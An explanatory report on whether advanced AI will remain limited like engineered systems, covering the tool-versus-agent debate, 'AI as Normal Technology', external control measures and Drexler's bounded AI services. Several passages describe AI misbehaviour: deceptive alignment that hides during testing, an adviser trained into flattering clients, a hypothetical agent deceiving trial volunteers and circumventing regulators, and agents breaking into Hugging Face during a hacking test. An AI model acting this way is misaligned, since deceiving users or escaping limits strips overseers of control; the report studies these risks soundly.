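# Whether advanced AI will be limited in capability and autonomy like other engineered systems

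## What limits an engineered system, and how the dispute about AI began

Engineered systems such as lifts, power stations and aircraft controls usually do a limited job in conditions their makers have tested, and some person or organisation has authority over them. Researchers disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will have similar limits. Some expect it to remain an ordinary technology, powerful but under human control. Others expect that general ability will lead AI systems to pursue open-ended aims, much as people do. The dispute is about both how much AI systems will be able to do and how far they will act without human approval. Several writers in this debate expect a limit on one but not the other.

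### Four kinds of engineering limit

Ordinary machines have four kinds of limit. A specification states what the machine must do and how often it may fail. A tested operating range is the set of conditions in which its makers have shown that it works. Protective devices, such as fuses and pressure valves, stop the machine or bring it to a safe state when something goes wrong. Finally, some person or body has the authority to forbid its use or switch it off.

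An aircraft's automatic landing system has all four. It uses radio signals from the ground to land the aircraft in fog too thick for the pilots to land by eye. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes criteria for approving the equipment in *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* (2026), and criteria for the airlines and crews that use it in *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations (AWO) for Takeoff, Landing* (2018). Both documents are guidance. They describe one way to satisfy the FAA, and an applicant may propose another.

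Under the specification, the aircraft must touch down between 200 and 2,700 feet past the start of the runway, with its outer wheels no more than 70 feet from the centreline. On a runway 150 feet wide, that leaves five feet to the edge. When nothing has broken, the FAA accepts at most a one-in-a-million chance of breaching each of these limits, and at most a one-in-ten-million chance of banking steeply enough to scrape a wing tip or an engine on the ground.

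Applicants must then show that the numbers hold across the expected range of winds, turbulence, aircraft weights and runway slopes. They do much of this by simulation, but also fly around 100 approaches in the real aircraft. Uneven ground before the runway can affect the landing, so the tests include a runway on a hilltop and one behind a 20-foot sea wall.

The protective devices are more complicated than an off switch. One accepted design has three autopilots, so that if one fails, the other two can still check each other. The FAA also requires an "alert height", normally no more than 200 feet above the runway. If a redundant part fails above that height, the crew must abandon the approach and climb away. If it fails below that height, the aircraft can land safely on the parts that still work, and the system must suppress warnings about the partial failure to avoid distracting the pilots.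 Engineers therefore have to work out in advance when stopping is no longer the safe course.

An automatic landing requires an airline authorised by the FAA, a specially trained crew and a suitably equipped runway. The strictest limit applies, so a crew cleared to land in 300 feet of visibility must observe 600 if their aircraft is cleared only for 600. The pilot can disconnect the system at any time, but the FAA says that a normal automatic landing should not need the pilot to step in. The system therefore carries out its narrow task without anyone approving each step, which shows that a system can have a good deal of autonomy within firm limits.

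### Capability, generality and autonomy

Capability is what a system can do at its best, which researchers measure by the tasks it completes and how well it does them. Generality is the range of tasks one system can do without anyone rebuilding it for each. Autonomy is how long a system acts, and with what consequences, without a person approving its steps. Goal-directedness is how much a system's behaviour works towards certain outcomes across varied circumstances.

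In this report, an agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of an objective, but usage varies widely. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science. The broadest, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, which would include a thermostat. Under a 2023 definition, an agent's actions must serve goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not require an agent to have a humanlike mind. They point out that a robot can cross a room and do complicated work there without having humanlike beliefs about the room.

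They also grade systems from 0 to 5 on several scales, including autonomy and generality. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, gets 3 for autonomy and 1 for generality. ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot from 2022, gets 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality, and a Waymo driverless car gets 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality. These grades are the two researchers' judgements, but the ordering is hard to dispute: the car works with the least supervision of the three, but it can't do unrelated tasks such as drafting a letter.

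The same separation appears in four familiar kinds of system.

| System | Capability | Generality | Autonomy | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Switches heating on and off | One task | Runs unattended for years, with small consequences | Slight: holds one temperature by one fixed response |
| Chess engine | Beats the best human players | One game | Picks every move alone, with no effect beyond the game | Strong, but only on the board |
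| Chatbot | High on many tasks, though uneven | Very wide | Low: each reply waits for a person's message | Weak to moderate: serves the request in hand |
| Coding agent | High on much software work | Wide, centred on software | High: edits files and runs programs for hours | Strong while the task lasts: tries another route when one fails |

The chess engine shows that a system can have superhuman capability without being general or having much reach into the world. The chatbot is general but has little autonomy. Only the coding agent ranks fairly high in every column, and the present dispute is mostly about systems like it.

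### The model, the agent and the service

People often use "the AI" for three different things. The model is the trained network, which takes in text or images and produces an output. The agent is a model together with a program that passes the model's outputs to tools such as a web browser, returns the results to the model and repeats this until the task is done. The service is what a company offers customers, which combines the agent or chatbot with user accounts, permissions, monitoring and terms of use.

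Each level allows different limits. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the model's training or train the model to refuse some requests. Whoever builds the agent can withhold tools or require a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each action before it takes effect. The company that runs the service can restrict who uses it and shut it down. Limits at the outer levels are easier to change but also easier to lose, because anyone with a copy of the model can build a different agent on it.

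The same model can therefore have very different effects in different settings. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser program that recommends trades with one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars, though the reasoning behind both might be identical. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise treats capability, autonomy and access as separate conditions, and distinguishes what a system can do from what people permit it to do. Power, a related term in this debate, means the ability to change one's environment, and it depends on access and resources as well as capability.

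A language model gets its abilities in two main stages. In the first, developers have it predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. After each prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. Predicting varied text well requires a great deal of grammar, factual knowledge and reasoning, which the model acquires without anyone programming them in. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model tries out responses or sequences of actions, each of which receives a numerical score, and training adjusts the model towards those that score well. The score may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. In the standard formulation, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise, the learner observes its situation, acts and receives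 a reward, and training increases the total reward over time. Developers thus choose the texts and the scoring, but they do not write out the resulting behaviour as the designers of a landing system would.

### From software agents to the present dispute

The debate over how much to hand over to software predates language models. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) records the two researchers' debates, at two conferences in early 1997, about whether programs should act on a user's behalf. Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, defended direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982 for interfaces in which the user points at things on the screen, sees the effect at once and can undo it. His main concern was responsibility, because people who control and understand each step can answer for the result. He also doubted that agents would be good enough.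 In a display of 4,700 young offenders' records, an odd line of dots turned out to be people arrested in drug raids and brought in on the same day. A viewer could spot the line in a moment, but Shneiderman did not see how anyone could program an agent to anticipate such patterns.

Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, answered that people with too much to do have to delegate. Her software agents would learn a user's interests, take the initiative and keep running while the user did something else. One of them, Kasbah, traded second-hand goods. A seller could tell it to ask $12 for a music CD, go no lower than $9 and finish within two months. Maes accepted that delegating meant giving up control over details and compared it to leaving a car with a mechanic.

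Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the billing of their debates suggested. Maes held that users must never feel out of control, and Shneiderman accepted hidden adaptive algorithms, like those in a car engine, provided the user could still predict what the whole system would do. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about autonomy. Kasbah's price floor and deadline are in effect a small specification, and they show that delegation can come with limits. But responsibility is harder to divide once a machine makes some of the choices. During the second debate, a colleague took pictures with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, and nearly all of them were spoiled because the camera focused on the poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman put part of the blame on himself, part on the colleague and perhaps part on the manufacturer.

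*Agentic Visualization* (2025) describes the same tension between software agency and human control in current systems. According to *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), interest in software agents had revived by then because language models could plan and carry out many steps in real software.

In May 2012 the argument moved to AI of human level and beyond. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. His argument about tools and agents, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, begins with Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the user to decide whether to take it. Karnofsky proposed building general AI in the same way. Both a tool and an agent would use the available data to calculate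 which action would most increase some quantity. An agent would then take that action, while a tool would present the calculation to a person. A system that supplies information or plans and leaves the action to people is called tool AI. Karnofsky had raised the idea in a 2011 discussion, as Gwern Branwen notes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He thought tool AI was far safer than an agent, and the natural default, since practically all existing software could run that way. He foresaw the reply that people would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. If so, he wrote, the remedy was security against reckless builders, and a theory of friendly agents would do little good because such builders would ignore it.

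Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied within weeks. He argued that the phrase "present the calculation to a person" hides much of the difficulty. No program can examine every possible action, so a powerful one must search selectively, and its designers need to understand what that search favours. The program must also choose how to explain its answer, which requires a model of the person reading it. If its score depends on the reader ending up with accurate expectations, it could score well by giving a patient a gloomy medical forecast that comes true because it drives the patient to despair. People would also be unable to check some plans, such as a DNA sequence that supposedly cures cancer, by reading them. Yudkowsky also disputed the history, pointing out that car engines adjust their fuel mixture and trading programs place orders without asking anyone.

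Later events partly supported each side. Chatbots turned out to have wide general ability while mostly just answering questions, which is closer to Karnofsky's picture than to his critics'. But because calculating is separate from executing, one programmer can replace "execute" with "display" and another can change it back. Companies did change it back when they connected their chatbots' models to browsers and code editors. The 2012 exchange did not settle whether people would keep choosing the safer setting once the other became more useful.

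The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought to a wide readership the case for concern about AI agents far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The engineer Eric Drexler answered in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that such ability could take the form of a collection of bounded services. Two rival texts followed in April 2025. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, and expected its effects to spread over decades. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a scenario in which AI agents take over AI research within a few years and, in one of its two endings, humans lose control.

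People who regard AI as an ordinary technology expect limits on both its capability and its autonomy. They think that some tasks leave little room to outdo skilled humans and that institutions will hold back AI's autonomy. Those who expect AI to take the form of bounded services foresee superhuman capability but limited autonomy, because each service does a set task with set resources in a set time. Those who expect open-ended agents think neither limit will last as systems become more general. Others see no natural barrier to capability or autonomy and expect limits only where people decide to impose them.

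## The view that AI will remain an ordinary technology under human control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, made the fullest case for this view in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*. In their usage, a "normal" technology can have major effects, as electricity did. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

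"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, presents its thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat it. The paper describes AI as a tool and argues that likening it to a human mind is neither accurate nor useful for understanding its effects on society. It predicts that this will stay true as AI advances, and that the largest economic and social effects will take decades. It argues that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that this requires neither drastic government action nor a technical breakthrough.

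A reader could accept the view's description of AI but reject its prediction, which also depends partly on people following its prescription. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) accept that human choices could bring about radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. Their original forecast described the median outcome, without probabilities. It extended to a world with AI much more advanced than that of 2025, and they declined to say what would come after. They wrote that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world, but not about computers.

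Narayanan and Kapoor also explain in the guide that a normal technology can have unpredictable effects, contrary to a common misreading. AI companions and the delusions that some people develop in long chatbot conversations surprised most observers. Many people expected AI to manipulate elections, but it did not. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that institutions should prepare to absorb surprises and recover from them, an approach they call resilience.

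### From capability to power

Narayanan and Kapoor begin their argument by setting aside the word "intelligence", which they think has no clear meaning when people use it to rank different species on one scale. They argue that what matters for society is power over one's surroundings. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because of their knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor write that modern humans are already superintelligent by the standards of people without technology.

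Narayanan and Kapoor describe the feared disaster as a chain of causes in which AI becomes more capable, its capability brings it power, and its power leads to a loss of human control. They accept the first step and say outright that capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. People could still prevent capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power, or make sure that powerful systems do not act against human interests. Writers who fear superintelligence tend to despair of preventing AI from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment, which means getting AI to act as its developers and users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor think people should instead break the link between capability and power.

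Proponents of this view argue that a model gains power only when people build a product around it, connect it to other systems and give it permissions. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Firms, regulators and individual users therefore have many chances to shape or reject particular uses. Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

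In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible takes the order literally and seizes the world's resources to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor reply with the example of a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They argue that organisations give a system bigger decisions only after it has handled smaller ones well, so a system that misread its orders would fail long before it controlled anything important.

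This reply works less well against a system that behaves well during testing and changes once it has more power. Researchers call this deceptive alignment, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some deception has already appeared in leading models. They regard it as an engineering problem. Defenders can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to detect deception, and place several layers of protection between the model and anything vital. These defenses all depend on tests revealing how a system will act when it has more power than it had during testing.

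Narayanan and Kapoor also argue against relying on the model's own values because a single request may not reveal the user's purpose. A criminal who wants to trick an employee into giving up a password may ask one model to summarise public profiles and another to write a persuasive email. Each request could be innocent, and only the criminal's own program shows how they are connected. A model that refused every such request would be useless for marketing, and giving it enough personal information to judge each user's intentions would create a new security risk. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put the main defences outside the model, in email filters, browsers and staff training. They expect such defences to help against misaligned AI as well. In the guide they say that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

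Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe from misaligned AI a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research might show whether it is. A risk can be speculative in this sense and still be large. They put misalignment in the same category as the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it was not, and further measurements settled the matter. Estimates of the chance of nuclear war are different, because no amount of observation would remove most of the uncertainty.

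None of these steps requires progress in AI to slow down. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, interest in the essay surged, and Narayanan and Kapoor warned that people who had moved towards their view because of the disappointment might not have understood it. They wrote that a weak product did not support the thesis, just as a breakthrough the next day would not count against it. Much of the news about AI is therefore not a test of the thesis. The evidence has to come chiefly from how much power people give to capable systems and whether they can take it back.

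### The ladder of generality

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to become more general. They picture the history of computing as a ladder on which each rung reduces the effort needed to get a computer to do a new task. Programmers once had to work out the logic of every task. Machine learning let them collect examples instead, and large language models have made some products, such as a translation program, almost trivial to build. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat any human at chess by playing against itself, given little more than the rules and enough computing power.

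Narayanan and Kapoor think that more general AI systems will reduce the work of developing applications only for some tasks, so they do not expect a system that can do everything as delivered. Chess suits such systems because a computer can simulate it perfectly and losing a game does no harm. Where mistakes are dangerous and simulation is poor, as with driverless cars, each round of learning has to go slowly. Organisations also rely on unwritten knowledge, which a system may have to learn separately in each industry or even in each firm. It is also unclear how many steps toward greater generality remain. Once they had programmable machines, the founders of AI thought general intelligence was close, and the organisers of a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College hoped that ten people could make significant progress in two months.

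One of their examples quickly became dated. In 2025 they pointed out that the software around a social media feed can run to a million lines, even though the machine learning inside it has become steadily more general. By September 2026, Narayanan reported, AI was writing nearly all the code at many companies and teams. He added that they still needed people and were releasing software only moderately faster. In his account, AI can take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task, while people do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. The ladder argument now depends less on the cost of programming and more on whether the work between tasks will remain hard to automate.

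### People with AI as the standard of comparison

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who have AI to help them, whereas people who claim that AI will surpass humans usually compare it with an unaided person. They argue that humans are special because they can use tools and absorb other intelligences into their own, and that AI is one more tool of this kind. Advances in AI therefore make people more capable too. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help.

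"AI as Normal Technology," by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, accepts that AI far outperforms people at some tasks. Chess rewards fast calculation, and a person teamed with a chess program can hardly do better than play the program's moves. But Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks resemble chess, and they expect no meaningful AI lead over trained people in political forecasting or in persuading people to act against their own interests. Where a task needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part while people keep control of the whole.

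Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nothing selected for the best possible performance at modern tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had never measured people by their biology. They argued that better data, training and software improve what people can do, and that some of that improvement will come from AI.

This answer makes the human side of the comparison stronger, but it doesn't establish who is in charge. A chess player who copies every move from a program is part of a superhuman team but contributes nothing to it. People keep control of a joint effort only if they can tell good advice from bad, or can at least reject it without losing too much. The comparison also depends on the AI being helpful. People who relied on misleading advice from an AI might be worse off than people with no AI, unless they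 had other tools they could trust.

### Controls short of approving every action

Narayanan and Kapoor think discussions of AI control concentrate too much on two extremes. One is to have a person approve every action. This loses most of the benefit of automation, so either the person starts approving actions without checking them or the system loses out to a less safe competitor. The other is to align the model and leave safety decisions to it. Narayanan and Kapoor see a limited role for both, but have more confidence in methods between the two, many of which come from older branches of engineering and computing. The table applies six of these methods to an imaginary AI agent that pays a company's suppliers.

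| Control | How it works | Use with the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing | Assessors check the system before release and at intervals afterwards | Accountants try it on old invoices, some of them forged |
| Monitoring | Operators watch for unexpected behaviour and step in when needed | Staff receive an alert when it pays a new supplier |
| Fail-safe | The system goes to a safe state when something malfunctions | It pays nothing if it cannot read an invoice |
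| Circuit breaker | Operations stop automatically at a set threshold | Payments stop when the day's total reaches £50,000 |
| Least privilege | The system has only the access its task requires | It can pay listed suppliers but cannot open the payroll |
| Reversible actions | People can undo what the system has done | Each payment waits a day, and staff can cancel it |

None of these controls requires the agent to care about the company. As with the automatic landing system, the agent's autonomy has firm limits even though nobody approves each step. Narayanan and Kapoor add newer ideas from AI safety research, such as having one AI system judge the actions that another proposes, having an agent refer risky or uncertain decisions to a person, and using simple, reliable systems to oversee more capable ones. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of instructing and overseeing AI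 systems, much as factory workers now tend machines. They also expect market forces to drive most of this change, because badly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth using.

The controls rest on different assumptions about how AI will fail. Backup systems help most when parts fail independently, but several copies of one model may all make the same mistake. A fail-safe requires a safe state to return to, which an aircraft a few feet above the runway may not have. Least privilege comes from computer security and assumes that someone will try to get in, so it is better suited to an AI system that looks for ways around its limits. All the controls are useful if advanced AI mostly makes mistakes, but those from computer security become much more important if it sometimes tries to evade its limits.

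### The earlier argument from engineering

Several scientists defended a similar conclusion before language models became widely used. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He made the case at greater length in 2018, in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*. He argued that intelligence is the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, and that the goal itself comes from somewhere else. In his view, humans combine intelligence with a wish to dominate rivals and gather resources because they were produced by natural selection, a competitive process, and a machine designed by engineers need not have that wish. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued similarly in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* that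 AI never needed to evolve, so it did not develop the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate.

Pinker's other main argument was that engineers develop AI in small steps, make it satisfy many conditions at once, test it before use and keep adjusting it for safety. He borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had remarked that civil engineers do not talk of building "bridges that don't fall down", because that is what building a bridge means. In 2017 the roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly wrote that less capable and less hostile machines would appear long before any hostile superintelligence, and that people would adapt both the machines and their surroundings along the way.

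Pinker argued that stories of AI causing disaster by taking an order literally are self-refuting. The designers would have to be brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. The machine would have to be capable of rewiring brains but unable to understand what people meant. He argued that weighing conflicting goals and understanding a speaker's intent are parts of intelligence, so nobody could build a highly intelligent machine and forget to include them.

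In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker gave institutions much of the credit for keeping technology in check. He argued that governments jailed and guillotined thinkers for their ideas when people still wrote with quills, while the most technologically advanced countries now tend to score best on democracy and human rights. If technology were the main cause of repression, Western countries should have become steadily less free as their machines improved. He inferred that laws and norms matter far more than the tools available to a government, and that an open society can adapt its institutions to control new technology.

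Some of Pinker's evidence is out of date. In 2018 he called every AI system an "idiot savant" that could do little beyond the problem its makers had set it, a description that general chatbots no longer fit. His separation of intelligence from motivation has held up better, but it gives no more reason to expect goodwill from an intelligent system than a wish to dominate. A system could also understand what people want without acting on it, as a fraudster does with his victims. The contrast between design and evolution fits older software better than language models, which get their behaviour from training. Russell himself has long warned that AI researchers do not yet build safety in as bridge engineers do.

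Narayanan and Kapoor's argument avoids most of these difficulties because it does not assume that AI will have harmless aims. Pinker expects good sense to come with intelligence, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to need protection whether or not it does.

### Scepticism about the technology itself

Other people expect AI to remain limited because they doubt the technology can go much further. The computer scientist Newport (2026) argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build superintelligent AI or even whether it is possible. If it is, he says, it would require many major innovations, and making language models larger will not be nearly enough. He regards the idea that the models will work out the missing steps themselves as science fiction that futurists have repeated since the 1960s.

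Newport was writing in September 2026, two months after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. He did not see the attack as a sign of emerging superintelligence. Millions of software developers use similar agents every day with few problems, he argued, but OpenAI had added dangerous features, removed restrictions and let many agents loose behind poor barriers. He compared this to sending a fleet of experimental driverless cars onto a motorway in the hope that one would avoid crashing for long enough to win a contest. He favours intervention against the companies involved, but not a halt to AI research.

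Newport, Narayanan and Kapoor all reject talk of imminent superintelligence. A large enough technical advance would refute Newport. But Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that capability will keep rising, so their main argument would survive such an advance as long as people still controlled what the system could reach.

The philosopher Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that tend to go together: that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon after it arrives. Newport rejects the first two. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt those too, but their case depends most on denying that the world would change so quickly.

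The Hugging Face attack is a difficult case for the idea that risks arise when people deploy AI, because it happened during a test, before any customer was involved. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that agents able to reach another company's computers are already operating in the world, even if their developer calls it a test, and that the principle of least privilege should have limited their access. That reply is reasonable, but it means that controls must also cover testing in the laboratory, since regulators who looked only at finished products would have missed this case.

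### What Narayanan and Kapoor concede

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Daniel Kokotajlo and two of his *AI 2027* co-authors. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft. The essay grew out of a two-day workshop where people from both camps looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

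Much of the agreement between Narayanan and Kapoor and the *AI 2027* side depends on what they call strong AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning systems that can learn, adapt, act alone and coordinate with each other at least as well as the best humans, and that do nearly everything humans do faster and more cheaply. The *AI 2027* side accepts that AI will broadly be a normal technology until such systems exist. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in return that if someone builds and deploys strong AGI within a decade, "things would not be normal at all". In the past, people moved to other work when machines took over theirs, but strong AGI would by definition be at least as good as people at adapting to the new work.

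Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect strong AGI to be developed. In their view, whether a system counts as strong AGI depends partly on its surroundings, so no laboratory could produce it simply by enlarging a language model. The system would have to learn from the real world, which would limit the pace of development. If strong AGI arrived within a decade anyway, their framework would have failed or stopped being useful. The framework might still be useful in the meantime if strong AGI came slowly.

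Both groups also agree that alignment is unsolved and that AI systems will remain misaligned on the current path, often in ways that tests do not detect. They want people to treat every system as possibly misaligned and never give one enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. They say current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as data centres, nuclear weapons or government decision-making. They support independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They agree that rapid improvements in AI would be dangerous if a company kept them secret.

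Both sides in the Asterisk essay expect undetected misalignment, so a great deal depends on external controls. Their remaining disagreement is about how long those controls will work. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think they can manage weaker systems but expect them to fail as AI becomes more and more superhuman, so they consider alignment essential. Narayanan and Kapoor consider alignment helpful but place more weight on the other controls.

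The thesis's authors also set limits on it. They left military AI out of the original essay because it involves secret capabilities and different pressures. They also separate their argument about jobs from their argument about misuse. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they pointed out that slow adoption by organisations does not hold attackers back. Misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk.

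They would rather strengthen these targets than restrict the release of models, because they estimate that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best. Their optimism is mainly about what institutions could do. Strengthening the targets would require legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and they admit that the US federal government is not known for being good at this.

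In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine learning conference in July 2026 that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. He still maintained that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. In his note that September, he wrote that the need for human work in AI development is a good thing and essential for people to remain in control. People need not check every task, he wrote, as long as they can oversee the whole process at enough points. He thought a fully closed loop, in which AI develops AI without people, could upset that balance, and that regulators would do better to target such a loop than to limit computing power.

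## The view that superhuman ability will come as bounded services

Eric Drexler expects AI to become much more capable than Narayanan and Kapoor do. He thinks it could eventually outperform people at practically every task, including AI research, but he denies that this ability has to belong to a single agent with lasting goals. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) instead describes a growing collection of AI services, many of them superhuman, that together could do whatever people asked. He wrote the report at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute in response to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

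Drexler calls his model comprehensive AI services. In his talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) explained that "comprehensive" plays the same role as "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI). He wanted a different term because people who say "AGI" usually mean an agent.

### How automated research leads to general ability

Drexler first points out that AI research and development consists of many loosely connected jobs, such as designing a network, devising a training method and building a test, and that none of them requires universal competence. His main argument is that if advances in AI make it possible to automate or speed up any human task, they will also automate or speed up the parts of AI research that people still do, because those parts are human tasks.

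When Drexler wrote, researchers had already used reinforcement learning to find better network designs and training algorithms. People still had to define the range of designs to search, and he expected AI research to depend on human insight for some time. But he also expected each improvement to become a shared tool that would speed up the next. In his account, the technology improves, possibly very fast, without any system modifying itself, whereas the older picture of runaway progress has one agent repeatedly rewriting itself.

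This process also produces services that develop new services. Suppose a hospital wants software to read a new kind of scan. One service would discuss the request with the staff, others would propose designs, train a system and test it, and another would monitor the system for errors in use. The hospital would gain a new ability without any change to the existing services. Drexler argues that general intelligence is this open-ended capacity to develop new abilities, and that the services can have it collectively.

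His argument relies on separating learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. An expert who took a drug that blocked new long-term memories would still be an expert. Software developers routinely separate the two. A maker of driverless cars, for example, can pool its fleet's experience, train a new version centrally, test it and send it to every car. Each car then runs a fixed program, which is easier to test than one that keeps changing.

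The future Drexler describes still includes agents. He counts a driverless car as one because it plans and acts in pursuit of a goal. He regards agents as useful products of AI development but sees no need for an agent to run that development.

### What makes a service bounded

A service in Drexler's sense performs a task for a client, either a person or another program. Developers typically optimise it "to deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". The bounds apply to what the system does, but its knowledge can be as broad as the task requires.

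Drexler's favourite example is translation. A superb translator of books would need to know history, chemistry and a great deal about human motives. But the system only turns one text into another, then starts afresh with the next. He considers such a system superintelligent but not an agent.

Drexler also argues that strong optimisation narrows a system's behaviour. If developers reward a translation system for quality and efficiency, any computation it uses for something else lowers its reward. Bostrom and others had warned that an agent with almost any long-term goal would have reason to protect itself and gather resources, since both would help it achieve that goal. Drexler replies that these strategies help only when a goal extends far into the future. A system with an hour to finish a translation would waste time by pursuing them.

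Advice is a harder case, because an adviser can influence events through the person it advises. Suppose a plan would bring a client a benefit of 100. The client has a 50% chance of adopting it after an honest description and a 90% chance after a flattering one. If developers score the adviser on actual results, the honest description scores 50 on average and the flattering one scores 90, so training favours flattery. Drexler proposes scoring the adviser on the result the plan would have if the client adopted it. Both descriptions then score 100, so the adviser gains nothing by manipulating the client.

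This partly answers Yudkowsky's 2012 objection that a tool must choose how to present its conclusions. Whether the plan itself is safe still depends on how well the system judges drawbacks and risks. Drexler also admits that a competitive market may reward the most appealing advice over the best.

### Where people decide in developing a drug

Drexler applied the model to medical research in response to a warning by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. Soares had imagined a superintelligent system told to cure cancer, and pointed out that the instruction would not rule out stealing resources, filling the world with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people for experiments. Drexler answered that medical research consists of many tasks that require separate skills, and that a developer would have little reason to train one generic system to do them all.

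Developing a single drug could be divided as follows.

| Stage | Work for AI services | Decisions for people | What an open-ended agent might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Review the evidence and rank proteins the drug could act on | Funders choose which project to support | Divert money from other projects |
| Designing the drug | Propose molecules, simulate them and score them | Chemists choose which ones to make | Seize more computers to extend the search |
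| Laboratory tests | Plan experiments, run the robots and report results | Reviewers approve any animal experiments | Build laboratories without permission |
| Trials in patients | Draft the trial and look for side effects | Regulators allow the trial and patients agree to join | Deceive or coerce volunteers |
| Treatment | Explain the benefits and risks | Regulators license the drug; doctors and patients decide whether to use it | Conceal side effects to keep the drug in use |

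In this arrangement, the people and organisations running the project hold the aim of getting the drug to patients, and each service finishes when it delivers its result. An open-ended agent would pursue that aim from one stage to the next by whatever means worked, so it would treat a regulator's refusal as an obstacle to overcome.

Other services would check the work, some by looking for flaws in a proposed trial and others by predicting which parts people would object to. Drexler thinks human oversight is part of the task here, because the law requires it and because people have to say what they want. He accepts that the need for speed will lead people to hand over tactical decisions, such as those in missile defence and financial trading. Strategic decisions allow more time, and a system able to make excellent decisions could instead offer people excellent options. He expects senior decision-makers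 to want to keep their authority.

A weakness of the scheme is that Drexler includes project management and resource allocation among the tasks that AI could automate. A service that coordinated every stage for years would be much less tightly bounded than one that scored molecules.

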